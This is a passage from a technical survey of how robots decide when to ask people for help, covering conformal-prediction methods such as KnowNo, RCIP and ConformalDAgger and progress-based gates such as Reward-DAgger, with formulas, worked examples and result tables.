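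In one kitchen example, the robot skipped a question it should have asked. The user wanted "the soda" put in "the drawer". There were a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers, but KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The user wanted exactly that, so it counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have been just as confident and put the Coke in the wrong place.

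### Separate limits for failures and questions

Conformal prediction keeps the average number of remaining options low, but a low average doesn't always mean few questions. If one situation leaves one option and another leaves three, the average is two and the robot asks once. If both leave two options, the average is the same but the robot asks twice. Ren and colleagues suggested, as future work, minimising the number of questions directly.

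Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP) lets the user limit both how often the robot fails and how often it asks questions (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024, *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*). For example, a user might accept failures in 20% of tasks and questions in 10%.

RCIP first predicts what the person intends and then works out the robot's best action for each possible intention. If two intentions lead to the same action, it adds their probabilities. Suppose a robot has to put a carrot in one of several bins, and the threshold is 0.25. The model gives a probability of 0.35 each to "the person wants it with the vegetables" and "the person wants it with the produce", and less than 0.25 to any other intention. Both intentions exceed the threshold, but if the vegetables and the produce share a bin, they lead to the same action, so the robot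 doesn't need to ask.

Besides the threshold, RCIP has an adjustable temperature, which controls how sharply the model's probabilities are concentrated on its top choice. Lidard and colleagues try 2,000 thresholds with five temperatures each. For every combination, they count how often the correct action is missing in 400 calibration examples and how often more than one action remains. A statistical test then picks out the combinations with strong evidence that both rates are below the user's limits. The test corrects for the fact that some of the 10,000 combinations will look good by luck. The user can choose any combination that passes.

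Sometimes no combination passes. In one simulation, fewer combinations passed as the limits on failures and questions became stricter, until none did. The user then has to accept more failures or more questions, or get a better predictor. KnowNo would have met the failure limit by asking as many questions as necessary.

In tasks with several steps, a wrong step can put the robot in a situation that the calibration examples don't cover, where it may ask for help more often. The guaranteed limit on questions is therefore the limit used in calibration plus the failure limit. If a user accepts failures in 15% of tasks and wants questions in no more than 40%, the calibration has to limit questions to 25%.

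Lidard and colleagues compared RCIP with KnowNo on four tasks, using the same failure limit for both. In the hallway task, two simulated cars had to pass through five narrow corridors without meeting, and the robot car was uncertain which corridor the other would take. In the household task, a simulated robot helped a person collect objects while keeping at least a metre away. The other two tasks used real robot arms to sort objects into bins.

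| Task | Success without help | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: help | RCIP: success | RCIP: help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 59% | 87% | 58% | 86% | 27% |
| Household | 61% | 88% | 58% | 86% | 0% |
| Sorting, one arm | 58% | 75% | 98% | 76% | 87% |
| Sorting, two arms | 40% | 75% | 93% | 75% | 85% |

RCIP needed less help on all four, by 8 to 58 percentage points. The large reductions came from the simulations. On the real arms, the robot still needed help in at least 85% of tasks, because the bins often fitted an object in more than one way.

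In the household task, the robot asked for help in 0% of runs, to the nearest percentage point, yet it succeeded 25 points more often than the version without help, so answers from people can't explain the gain. Similarly, in the hallway task with a better predictor, the robot asked in only 4% of runs, yet success rose from 68% to 87%. One possible reason is that RCIP also changes which action the robot takes when it doesn't ask, by combining intentions and adjusting the temperature. The comparison without help therefore doesn't show how much the questions contributed in these two cases. The comparison with KnowNo is more informative because both methods reached about the same success rate.

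RCIP shares most of KnowNo's conditions. It doesn't cover failures of movement, and it assumes that the person's intention is on a fixed list and that the person can put it into words.

### Questions a person wouldn't need to ask

The help rate doesn't distinguish reasonable clarifying questions from merely annoying ones. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests the difference with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. Both instructions in a pair are for the same kitchen, but one is clear and the other is ambiguous. In one pair, the robot has to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug", and the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one.

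They sort the ambiguous instructions by what it would take to resolve them:

- In 42%, the answer depends on the user's preference, as with the mugs. The robot should always ask.
- In 42.5%, common sense is enough, such as knowing that one toasts bread in a toaster. The robot should rarely ask.
- In 15.5%, the choice affects safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave. The robot should mostly work this out too, although an obvious question is less of a nuisance here.

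By this standard, a competent robot wouldn't need to ask which of the two bowls the user means. Metal doesn't belong in a microwave, so the user must mean the plastic bowl. KnowNo asks because the model gave the metal bowl a probability of 0.41. It applies the same threshold whether the uncertainty comes from a gap in the model's common sense or from a preference that only the user can know.

Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods, LAP and LofreeCP, on the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. LAP multiplies each option's probability by an estimate of whether the objects it mentions are present and another of whether the action is possible and safe. LofreeCP doesn't use token probabilities, so it also works with models whose providers keep them private. Ivanova and colleagues found that all the methods had difficulty with the new instructions,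 and they conclude that token probabilities are probably a poor measure of a model's uncertainty.

This doesn't contradict KnowNo's guarantee, which holds however poor the probabilities are. But a robot with poor probabilities can only keep its failure rate down by asking unnecessary questions. The newest of the four models came out in 2024, and later ones may well have better common sense, though they would still have to ask about the mugs.

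The test also describes every kitchen in text, so it can't show what happens when a camera misidentifies an object. It includes a suitable question and answer for each ambiguous instruction, but Ivanova and colleagues didn't use them to score the methods because most of the methods have no specific way of writing questions. KnowNo only asks the user to choose among the options that remain. Ren and colleagues proposed, as a later step, open-ended questions chosen to reveal as much as possible about a user's preferences.

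### Better probabilities, fewer questions

Later work tries to reduce the number of questions by improving the scores used in calibration. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to choose among movements that a robot's policy proposes, and applies conformal prediction to the model. Poor scores lead to large prediction sets and too many questions, as they did with GPT-3.5. To improve the scores, the method splits the model's judgement into separate parts, which makes its probabilities more accurate even before calibration. The paper reports high coverage with a lower help rate.

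*CoFineLLM* (2025) changes the language model itself, fine-tuning the planner (training it further on examples of the task) to make its prediction sets smaller. In experiments, this consistently gave smaller sets and fewer requests for help than the alternatives. The guarantee still holds as long as the calibration examples stay out of the training data.

Ren and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning GPT-3 in 2023. The model answered the multiple-choice questions poorly, and even with thousands of training examples it overfitted, learning them too closely to do well on new ones.

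## ConformalDAgger: keeping the trigger calibrated when the person changes

KnowNo's guarantee requires new situations to come from the same source as its calibration examples. In interactive imitation learning, this soon stops being true. The robot retrains after each round of takeovers, so a threshold set in advance is based on the errors of an earlier policy. The new policy also takes the robot into different states. The supervisor may also start to want something else, which *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) calls expert shift. In the paper's main example, a person teaches a robot arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard with a straight stroke, and later switches to a zigzag.

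The variance between networks, which triggers calls in EnsembleDAgger, is a poor way to detect such a change. The whiteboard looks the same, and all the networks learned the straight stroke from the same demonstrations, so they still agree. Only the supervisor's new actions show that the policy is out of date. Zhao and colleagues' ConformalDAgger therefore adjusts the robot's uncertainty estimate during the task, whenever a person supplies an action.

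### Widening after a miss, narrowing after a hit

KnowNo's robot chooses from a list, but an arm's actions are numbers, so the prediction set becomes an interval around the action that the policy proposes. If the supervisor's action lies inside the interval, that is a hit, and otherwise it is a miss. Online conformal prediction changes the interval after each step. In the version that Zhao and colleagues build on, called quantile tracking, the rule is

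q_new = q + γ(err − α)

where q is the distance from the proposed action to the edge of the interval, err is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, α is the target miss rate, and γ sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.1, a miss widens the interval by 0.9γ and a hit narrows it by 0.1γ. It takes nine hits to undo one miss, so the width settles where about one step in ten is a miss.

Here are a few steps with invented numbers, for a gripper moving along a line, with γ = 1 cm:

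| Step | Interval around the proposed position | Distance to the supervisor's position | Result | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 2.0 cm | 1.2 cm | Hit | ± 1.9 cm |
| 2 | ± 1.9 cm | 1.5 cm | Hit | ± 1.8 cm |
| 3 | ± 1.8 cm | 3.0 cm | Miss | ± 2.7 cm |
| 4 | ± 2.7 cm | 2.9 cm | Miss | ± 3.6 cm |
| 5 | ± 3.6 cm | 3.1 cm | Hit | ± 3.5 cm |

The supervisor's behaviour changes at step 3, and the interval catches up two steps later.

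Over many steps, the miss rate approaches the target α. Over T steps, q changes by γ times the number of misses minus αT. If q exceeds B, the largest possible error, every step is a hit and q falls. If q drops below zero, every step is a miss and q rises. The total change is therefore at most B + γ, so the miss rate is within (B + γ)/(γT) of α. With B = 10 cm and γ = 1 cm, that is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps, but 22 points after 50.

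This holds for any sequence of events, even if the supervisor changes strategy at every step. But after every step, the robot has to find out what the supervisor would have done.

### A joystick with two directions and an arm with seven joints

Some people with physical impairments use a joystick to steer a robot arm. The joystick has two directions and the arm has seven joints, so a network has to work out which joint speeds the user wants. In *Conformalized Teleoperation*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) used online calibration to measure how reliable this translation is.

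The network predicts a speed for each joint, with a lower and an upper limit. Calibration then multiplies the distances from the predicted speeds to their limits by a common factor, based on how far earlier limits fell short. For instance, if the limits are 0.1 either side of the predicted speed, a factor of 2 moves them out to 0.2. After a miss, the software picks the factor from a higher percentile of the past shortfalls, and after a hit from a slightly lower one. Because the original limits depend on the arm's position and the joystick command, the robot's uncertainty can vary between commands. In one example, it was lower for a push towards an object than for a pull backwards.

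The target was to include the user's intended movement 90% of the time:

| Task and user | Network's own limits | After online calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cup, where half of the demonstrations used the lip and half the handle | 52.7% | 92.6% |
| Reaching for one of two objects by a direct path | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| The same, by a very indirect path | 68.8% | 90.2% |

Unfamiliar ways of using the joystick were harder. With four of them, three from real people, the network's own limits covered less than 10% of the intended movements. Calibration raised the coverage, but not to 90%, because each test was one short movement.

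Coverage was less predictable with an ensemble of five networks than with calibration. In a simple navigation task, the ensemble's intervals covered 81.7% of movements, while the calibrated intervals covered 92.7%. When the demonstrators always grasped the handle, the ensemble covered 100%, compared with 93.8% for calibration, but its intervals were about 17 times as wide.

A wide interval was a useful warning in the reaching task, where the network's average error was more than twice as large when the interval was above a threshold as when it was below. However, the method can't distinguish a real choice, such as lip or handle, from places where demonstrators moved imprecisely because precision didn't matter. A robot should ask about the choice but usually not about the imprecision. *Conformalized Teleoperation* did not test requests for help.

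The researchers also knew the intended joint movement at every step, because they recorded the arm's path first and then added the joystick commands. Zhao notes in *Towards Proactive Robot Learners that Ask for Help* that real users would find it difficult to give constant feedback.

### Feedback only when a person responds

A robot that works alone most of the time gets much less information, because the software can compare the policy's proposal with the supervisor's action only when the supervisor takes over. If the robot asks for help only when its interval is wide, a narrow interval can stay narrow, because the robot makes no requests and the software never records a miss. Some feedback therefore has to arrive when the robot hasn't asked for it.

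Intermittent quantile tracking, which Zhao and colleagues introduce for this situation, leaves the interval unchanged when no feedback arrives. When it does, the rule is

q_new = q + (γ/p)(err − α)

where p is the probability that feedback would arrive at that step. If p is 0.2, the software sees one such step in five, so each counts five times to stand in for the others. With γ = 1 cm and α = 0.1, a miss then widens the interval by 4.5 cm and a hit narrows it by 0.5 cm. When the robot is certain to get an answer because it asked, p is 1 and the changes are only 0.9 cm and 0.1 cm. Without this correction, the steps on which the robot asks would have too much influence on the width.

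If p never changes, dividing by it has the same effect as choosing a larger γ. Zhao and colleagues first tested the rule on share and electricity prices, with p fixed at 10%, 50% or 90% in each test. These tests show that the method can work with sparse feedback, but not how well it corrects for feedback that is more likely at some steps than at others.

For a constant γ, their bound on the gap between the miss rate and the target is

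(B + γ/p_min)/(γT)

where p_min is the lowest probability of feedback at any step. With B = 10 cm, γ = 1 cm and 1,000 steps, the gap is at most 1.5 percentage points if p_min is 0.2, and 11 points if it is 0.01. The proof makes no assumption about how the states or the supervisor's actions change, but it does require that

- the errors have an upper limit,
- the software knows p, and p is never zero, and
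- among steps that look the same to the robot, feedback is no more likely when the robot is wrong.

An attentive supervisor violates the last condition by stepping in because the robot is going wrong. The software's data then includes too large a share of the misses, so the interval becomes too wide and the robot calls for help unnecessarily. If a supervisor is distracted at difficult moments, the data includes too few misses, so the interval becomes too narrow and the robot fails to call when it should.

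Zhao and colleagues state the bound as if it applied to every run, but their proof averages over when feedback randomly arrives. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes the guarantee as an average of this kind. The bound can't hold for every run, because if no feedback arrives, the interval never changes, however often it misses.

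Multiple-choice questions give a different kind of partial feedback. If KnowNo's list contains the right option, the user's answer reveals it, but otherwise the robot learns only that the right option was missing. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) shows that, roughly speaking, a robot can still reach its target coverage in the long run if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed strategy.

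### The ConformalDAgger loop

ConformalDAgger starts from demonstrations and retrains after each episode, as DAgger does, but it uses the width of the interval to decide when to call:

1. At the start of each episode, the software resets the interval to a small width.
2. At each step, the policy proposes an action, and the software compares the width of the interval with a threshold.
3. If the interval is too wide, the robot asks the supervisor to act. The supervisor may also step in without being asked.
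4. If the supervisor acts, the software updates the interval and stores the action as a training example. Otherwise, the robot carries out its own action and the interval stays the same.

If the supervisor steps in unasked with probability h and the robot asks with probability r, the probability of feedback is p = h + r − hr, assuming the supervisor always answers. For h = 0.2 and r = 0.5, p is 0.6.

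ConformalDAgger sets the width of its interval using only earlier feedback, whereas the joystick method varies the width with what the robot is facing. ConformalDAgger's interval is therefore equally wide around any action the policy might propose. Its gate reacts to recent errors, so it can't call for help with an unfamiliar object until someone has corrected the robot at least once. EnsembleDAgger can call for help before any correction if its networks propose different actions for the object.

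### When the goal moves

The main simulation had a robot carry a cup to a goal. It started with 10 demonstrations and had 15 episodes of two attempts each, with a program as the supervisor. At 20% of the steps, chosen at random, the program stepped in unasked. From episode 5, it wanted the cup in a different place. Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds so that all the methods asked for little help before the change, and averaged the results over five runs:

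| After the goal moved | ConformalDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with feedback, in episode 5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| Highest miss rate | 40% | 100% |
| Miss rate in later episodes | 20% | 40% |

The supervisor gave feedback at a fifth of the steps anyway, so ConformalDAgger must have asked for help at about half of the steps and EnsembleDAgger at about an eighth. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was also closer to the supervisor's in both its individual actions and its path. SafeDAgger, like EnsembleDAgger, reacted too little, while LazyDAgger asked for more help than ConformalDAgger.

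The comparison of miss rates somewhat favours ConformalDAgger, because EnsembleDAgger has no interval of its own. Zhao and colleagues gave it an uncalibrated interval extending three standard deviations either side of the average action. The comparison of the policies is fairer, although ConformalDAgger's policy also had more new examples to learn from.

When the supervisor kept the same goal, the robot asked for little help and performed about equally well with every method. The same was true of ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger when only the robot's starting position changed. When the goal moved gradually, in three stages, the robot asked for more help with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger at the second stage and about as much at the other two. Its policy also adapted faster with ConformalDAgger.

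The choice of threshold mattered less for ConformalDAgger than for EnsembleDAgger. At a threshold of 0.03, both methods detected the new goal, but they had also asked for help at 70–80% of the steps in the first episode, before anything had changed. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger did not detect the change. ConformalDAgger still adapted at 0.15, but above that it might not ask for help at all and would have to rely on the supervisor stepping in.

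Zhao and colleagues also tried the ring-and-cylinder task from the ThriftyDAgger experiments, with a program as the supervisor. ConformalDAgger asked for help more often than the other methods they tested, and its policy succeeded more often on its own, whether or not they moved the cylinder.

### A sponge and a whiteboard

In the test on a real robot arm, a person used a virtual-reality controller to demonstrate the straight wipe 50 times. A diffusion policy that took camera images as input then performed the task 25 times with the person on call, and was then retrained. When the robot needed help, it stopped and showed an alert on a screen, and the person steered it for 16 time steps, or about a second. The software also requested help at random, with a probability of 20%, to imitate a person who steps in unasked.

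When the person still wiped in a straight line, ConformalDAgger's interval stayed below the threshold during the episode that Zhao and colleagues examined. Small inconsistencies in the person's steering widened it a little, but not enough to trigger a call. When the person had switched to zigzags, the interval crossed the threshold about halfway through. The robot's own calls added up to about 35 time steps of human control. EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger asked for only slightly more help than before. LazyDAgger made calls similar to ConformalDAgger's, but not in every episode, so it collected less data on the new stroke.

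After retraining, the ConformalDAgger arm wiped in a clearer zigzag than the arms trained with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger. Zhao and colleagues judged this by eye and reported no success rate. For EnsembleDAgger, they drew three actions from a single policy. The spread of those actions mostly reflects how varied the demonstrations were, not how little the robot knows, so an ensemble of separately trained policies might have done better.

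### Misses in a row

A long-run average doesn't show when the misses occur. A robot could have 100 misses in a row just after the supervisor changes strategy, then 900 hits, and still meet a 10% target miss rate. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) contrasts this average with a stronger measure, the probability of a hit at a particular step given everything that has happened so far. Just after a shift, that probability can be close to zero even though the average has hardly changed.

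Misses did come in clusters in Zhao and colleagues' test on Amazon's share price. The table shows the results for one of their forecasting models, with the same settings throughout and a target coverage of 90%:

| Share of prices revealed | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.2% | 28.8 | 131.0 |
| 50% | 88.5% | 11.4 | 72.9 |
| 90% | 88.7% | 9.0 | 66.8 |

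With the least feedback, coverage was slightly better, but the longest run of misses was three times as long and the intervals were twice as wide. The run lengths are averages over five repetitions. If misses occurred independently one time in ten, even nine in a row would be extremely unlikely.

A robot's episodes are also much shorter than a series of share prices. ConformalDAgger resets its interval at the start of each episode, so it never runs long enough for the long-run guarantee to apply. With the invented figures used above and feedback at a fifth of the steps, the bound for a 100-step episode is 15 percentage points, which allows a miss rate of up to 25%. The 20% miss rate in the later episodes of the cup simulation is consistent with this, although Zhao and colleagues aimed for 10% in their other experiments.

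More feedback didn't always help in the short run. When the goal stayed the same and the program intervened at 50% or 90% of the steps, the many hits narrowed the interval too much, and the miss rate rose above its target.

### The price of checking

The method depends on unprompted feedback. On the real arm, every episode began with an interval too narrow to trigger a call, and only feedback could widen it. Without the random requests, a robot whose supervisor never stepped in would never have called for help, even after the switch to zigzags.

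These checks take up a person's attention even when the robot is doing well. In a 100-step task, random feedback at 20% of the steps requires 20 human actions, in about 16 separate takeovers. If each switch causes a delay of 60 time steps, as in the earlier example of a supervisor who has to walk to the robot, the burden is 16 × 60 + 20 = 980 units, nearly ten times the length of the task. Taking over for 16 steps at a time, as on the real arm, reduces the number of switches. But random checks also provide an estimate of how often the robot is wrong when it doesn't ask, which no other gate in the DAgger family provides.

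*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies how few checks are enough when a system must either make a prediction or ask for the answer at each step, and so never finds out whether the predictions it used were right. The system asks at random, and every question counts as a miss, so it can't reach its coverage target by asking all the time. Over T steps, it asks on average in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% of 1,000 steps or 1% of a million. The guaranteed limit on its coverage shortfall shrinks at the same rate, so halving both takes eight times as many steps.

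Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing when to ask, based on the current input and everything seen so far, can't improve these guarantees in the worst case. Choosing this way may help when events follow a pattern. ConformalDAgger depends on one such pattern, which is that a supervisor who has just wiped in a zigzag will probably want a zigzag at the next step too.

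## Reward-DAgger: task progress instead of policy uncertainty

Most of the gates described so far use a robot's actions to decide when it needs help, whereas *Reward-DAgger* uses the robot's progress on the task. A model separate from the policy uses camera images to estimate how much of the task is done, and the robot calls for help when this estimate drops or stops rising. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık developed the method because a policy changes with every round of training, so a gate tied to it needs retraining or recalibration each time. They also wanted a gate that works with newer kinds of policy, whose uncertainty is harder to interpret.

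### Policies with more than one answer

A diffusion policy generates movements by removing noise from random numbers, so it can produce different movements in the same situation, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A vision-language-action model is a much larger policy, pretrained on many tasks, that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Some of these models also generate movements by removing noise.

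The variance of such a policy's outputs can mislead a gate, as it did with ensembles. He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, tested this variance on a simulated robot that had to put a green cup inside a red one. The variance was highest as the robot approached the first cup, which it always grasped successfully. It was low during the insertion, where the robot always failed without help. With a threshold on variance, the robot would therefore have called the operator during the approach but not during the insertion.

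### Checking a plan with the denoising network

Diff-DAgger, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses the network that removes the noise to check the plan that comes out:

1. The policy proposes a sequence of movements.
2. The software adds random noise to this sequence.
3. The network predicts the noise from the noisy sequence and the current observation, as it did in training.
4. The software measures the squared error of the prediction and averages it over 512 random draws.
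5. If this average, the denoising loss, exceeds a high percentile of the losses on the training data, usually at two steps in a row, the robot calls the expert.

At the obstacle, a plan to go left and a plan to go right both resemble training examples, so the loss is low for either. In an unfamiliar situation, the loss rises because the network was not trained on similar plans. The method needs only one policy instead of the several in an ensemble.

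Lee and colleagues compared the gates in the same kind of 100-episode test that they used for the ensemble:

| Task | Diff-DAgger: calls in failing episodes | Diff-DAgger: calls in successful episodes | ThriftyDAgger: calls in failing episodes | ThriftyDAgger: calls in successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 23% | 95% | 79% |
| Pushing a block, one expert | 83% | 8% | 100% | 98% |
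| Pushing a block, two experts | 100% | 48% | 58% | 34% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 18% | 26% | 69% |

With one expert, ThriftyDAgger, which calls for help when a state is unfamiliar or failure seems likely, gave a false alarm in almost every successful episode. Diff-DAgger did much better, but with two experts it still called for help in nearly half of the successful episodes. The last row needs some caution because the paper's 21% overall accuracy for ThriftyDAgger on that task is below its accuracy on both failing and successful episodes, and overall accuracy has to lie between the two.

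With the same number of expert demonstrations, Diff-DAgger's final policy plugged in the charger in 84% of trials using camera images, compared with 49% for cloning and 47% for ThriftyDAgger. But a low denoising loss only means that a plan resembles what the demonstrators did in similar-looking situations, so a plan can have a low loss and still fail.

### Calling where the options diverge

He and colleagues also use the denoising network, but they treat a choice between several valid actions as a reason to call for help. Their method assumes that the policy outputs target positions for the robot's hand. The software picks many points close to the hand's current position and feeds each one to the network as if it were a proposed action. For each point, the network returns an arrow showing which way to move the point to reach a likely action. The arrows point the same way if the policy has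 one clear target and form two groups if it has two.

The software sorts the arrows into groups with a statistical clustering method and calculates

uncertainty = D + αV

where D is the average of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between each pair of groups, V is the spread within the groups, and α is a constant. Two groups that point the same way give a D of 0, two at right angles give 1, and two in opposite directions give 2. The robot calls when the uncertainty exceeds the 95th percentile of its values on held-out data.

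In one simulation, the robot had learned to open any of three drawers but wasn't told which one the operator wanted. Without help, it opened the bottom drawer in 85% of trials, the middle one in 15% and the top one never. With the new gate, it called for help when it had to choose. The operator indicated the drawer by steering the robot towards it for a few steps, and the robot did the rest itself.

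He and colleagues compared how many steps of human control each method needed before every attempt succeeded:

| Task | He and colleagues | Diff-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Length of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting unfamiliar objects | 16.9 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 76.6 |
| Stacking cups | 5.4 | 32.0 | 21.2 | 147.8 |
| Opening the right drawer | 8.0 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 114.8 |

The operator controlled the robot for four steps per call, so the cup task took one or two calls. A real arm completed four tasks with a person in control for about 8.3% of the steps, but He and colleagues did not test the other gates on it.

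The corrections were also good training data. On the real arm, training on 80 steps of corrections raised the success rate with unfamiliar objects from 16% to 63%, while training on 132 steps of complete new demonstrations raised it to only 31%.

The calls are worth making only if the operator cares which option the robot takes, as the operator did with the drawer. If the robot could pass an obstacle on either side, D would be just as high, but the call would be a false alarm.

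### Unusual observations and learned failure scores

A gate can also ignore the proposed action and look only at what the robot observes. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a system called FAIL-Detect and test nine scores with it. Their own score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into numbers that follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero. A familiar observation should produce numbers typical of this distribution, and an unusual one should produce numbers further from zero. The score is the squared distance from zero. If an observation became just two numbers, 0.5 and −1, it would score 1.25, and if it became 4 and 3, it would score 25.

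The threshold varies during the task, since a score that is normal while the robot releases an object may indicate a problem while it carries one. Xu and colleagues set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful attempts. As long as conditions stay the same, at most a chosen share of successful attempts will trigger a false alarm.

In simulation, logpZO was the most accurate score in 9 or 10 of 16 comparisons (the paper gives both figures). The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy, which counts failures and successes equally, as in the ARMADA tests.

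Xu and colleagues also changed the conditions of two tasks on real robot arms. In one, they crumpled the towel that the robot had to fold and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In the other, they gave the robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds from normal conditions, most scores produced many false alarms, in some cases for nearly every successful attempt. Thresholds from successful attempts in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those attempts first. Xu and colleagues add that many of the successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

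SAFE, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, takes its signal from inside the policy. In the version that *Reward-DAgger* tests, a second network computes a failure score from the features in the last layer of a vision-language-action model. This network must be retrained when the policy changes. Li and colleagues did not include AIM, the adaptive intervention mechanism that Cai, Peng and Zhou train on human takeovers, in their comparison.

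### Two windows on progress

Reward-DAgger estimates progress with Robometer-4B, a general-purpose model that other researchers trained on many robot tasks. From the instruction and the camera images so far, it outputs a number between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues look for two patterns in this number. It drops quickly when the robot undoes its work, for example by letting an object slip, and it levels off when the robot is stuck, for example because it keeps failing to grasp an object.

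To detect both, they use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. The software ranks the estimates in a window from lowest to highest and checks how closely the ranks follow the order in time. If every estimate is higher than the one before, ρ is 1. If every estimate is lower, it is −1, and if there is no trend it is close to 0. The robot calls for help if

(ρ_short < −0.9 and drop ≥ 0.05) or ρ_long < 0.0

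where the drop is the difference between the highest estimate in the short window and the current one. The short window covers 75 steps and the long one 225, so the paper writes the whole configuration as (75, −0.9, 0.05, 225, 0.0).

Here is how the rule works on invented windows of only five estimates:

| Progress estimates | ρ | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.45, 0.52 | 1.0 | 0 | No call |
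| 0.62, 0.60, 0.48, 0.35, 0.31 | −1.0 | 0.31 | Call in either window |
| 0.500, 0.499, 0.497, 0.496, 0.494 | −1.0 | 0.006 | Call in the long window only |
| 0.40, 0.43, 0.41, 0.42, 0.39 | −0.3 | 0.04 | Call in the long window only |

The third row shows why the short window needs a minimum drop. Rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so a tiny, steady decline looks the same as a large one caused by a dropped object.

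The simulated robots took 20 steps per second, so the windows are 3.75 and 11.25 seconds long. Neither check starts until its window is full. The long-window check is also slow to react later on. If the robot makes progress and then gets stuck, the earlier rise keeps ρ positive until most of it has left the window. A robot can therefore fumble for several seconds before it calls for help.

### Detection and transfer

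Li and colleagues recorded 200 attempts by a diffusion policy on each of four tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. For each task, they used 50 attempts to train the gates that needed training and tested every gate on the other 150. Reward-DAgger's best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on each task, higher than that of ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger, SAFE, logpZO and the method of He and colleagues. SAFE was at some disadvantage because it was designed for vision-language-action models.

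A gate could be nearly perfectly accurate by waiting until the time limit, because only failed attempts last that long, so its speed matters too. Reward-DAgger needed on average 12 to 18 seconds of the 40-second limit (30% to 45%) to reach a balanced accuracy of 0.95, and 7 to 9 seconds to reach 0.80. These times run from the start of the attempt because Li and colleagues did not mark when each mistake began, so they don't show how long after a mistake the robot called for help.

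Both windows were useful. With only the short window, the gate never reached 0.95 on three of the four tasks. With only the long window, it reached 0.95 on all four, but on three of them it did so later than with both windows.

A configuration tuned on one task did not transfer reliably to others. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on how strictly Li and colleagues selected the configuration. When they tuned it on three tasks and tested it on a fourth, balanced accuracy did not fall on average at most settings, and the calls came 7–9% later than with a configuration made for that task. One of these configurations still lost 11 points on a further task. The final configuration, tuned on four tasks, lost 1.3 points on one new task and gained 0.4 on another.

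Li et al. did not test the other gates this way. He et al. also use one rule for all tasks, the 95th percentile, but they have to compute its value from each task's data.

### Four tasks on a real arm

Li and colleagues then used the same configuration on a real arm controlled by π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model. The robot worked until the gate triggered a call, and a person then steered it for the rest of the attempt. After collecting 1,500 steps of corrections, they retrained the policy, and then they repeated the process once. They tested each policy in 20 trials without help:

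| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Only Reward-DAgger improved the policy on all four tasks. But each success rate comes from just 20 trials, so the differences amount to only a few successes. ThriftyDAgger led on the bread task by one success. The block-stacking rates of 80% and 55% represent 16 and 11 successes, and two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in six. Over all four tasks, Reward-DAgger's policies succeeded in 51 of 80 trials, Diff-DAgger's in 44 and ThriftyDAgger's in 42, up from 39 before training. These results favour Reward-DAgger but are not conclusive.

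The paper also reports the return on human effort, defined here as the success rate with help divided by 1 plus the share of attempts with a call. For this measure, an annotator looked at the state of the task when the gate triggered and judged whether a person could still have completed it. If so, the attempt counted as a success, though nobody had to carry out the rescue. These judgements don't affect the success rates in the table.

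Because each figure comes from 20 attempts, one can work back from it to the number of calls. Reward-DAgger's final return on the stacking task was 0.643, and the only whole numbers that fit are 18 successes with help and calls in 8 attempts. The robot succeeded alone in 16 attempts and failed in 4, so at least four of the eight calls were false alarms. The same calculation for all four tasks, after the last round of training, gives these totals:

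| | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts with an unnecessary call | 10–12 of 51 | 26–32 of 42 | 2–10 of 44 |
| Failing attempts with a call in time for a rescue | 27 of 29 | 30 of 38 | 18 or 21 of 36 |

Li and colleagues write that ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often called during successful attempts, particularly in early rounds, and that Reward-DAgger rarely did. The totals confirm this for ThriftyDAgger, which called in well over half of the successful attempts. By the last round, Diff-DAgger was instead calling too late or not at all in about half of the failing attempts. Reward-DAgger had the best balance, but it still called unnecessarily in about a fifth of the successful attempts. On the basket task, which is unlike the examples used to train Robometer, it called unnecessarily in at least 9 of 15 attempts before any retraining.

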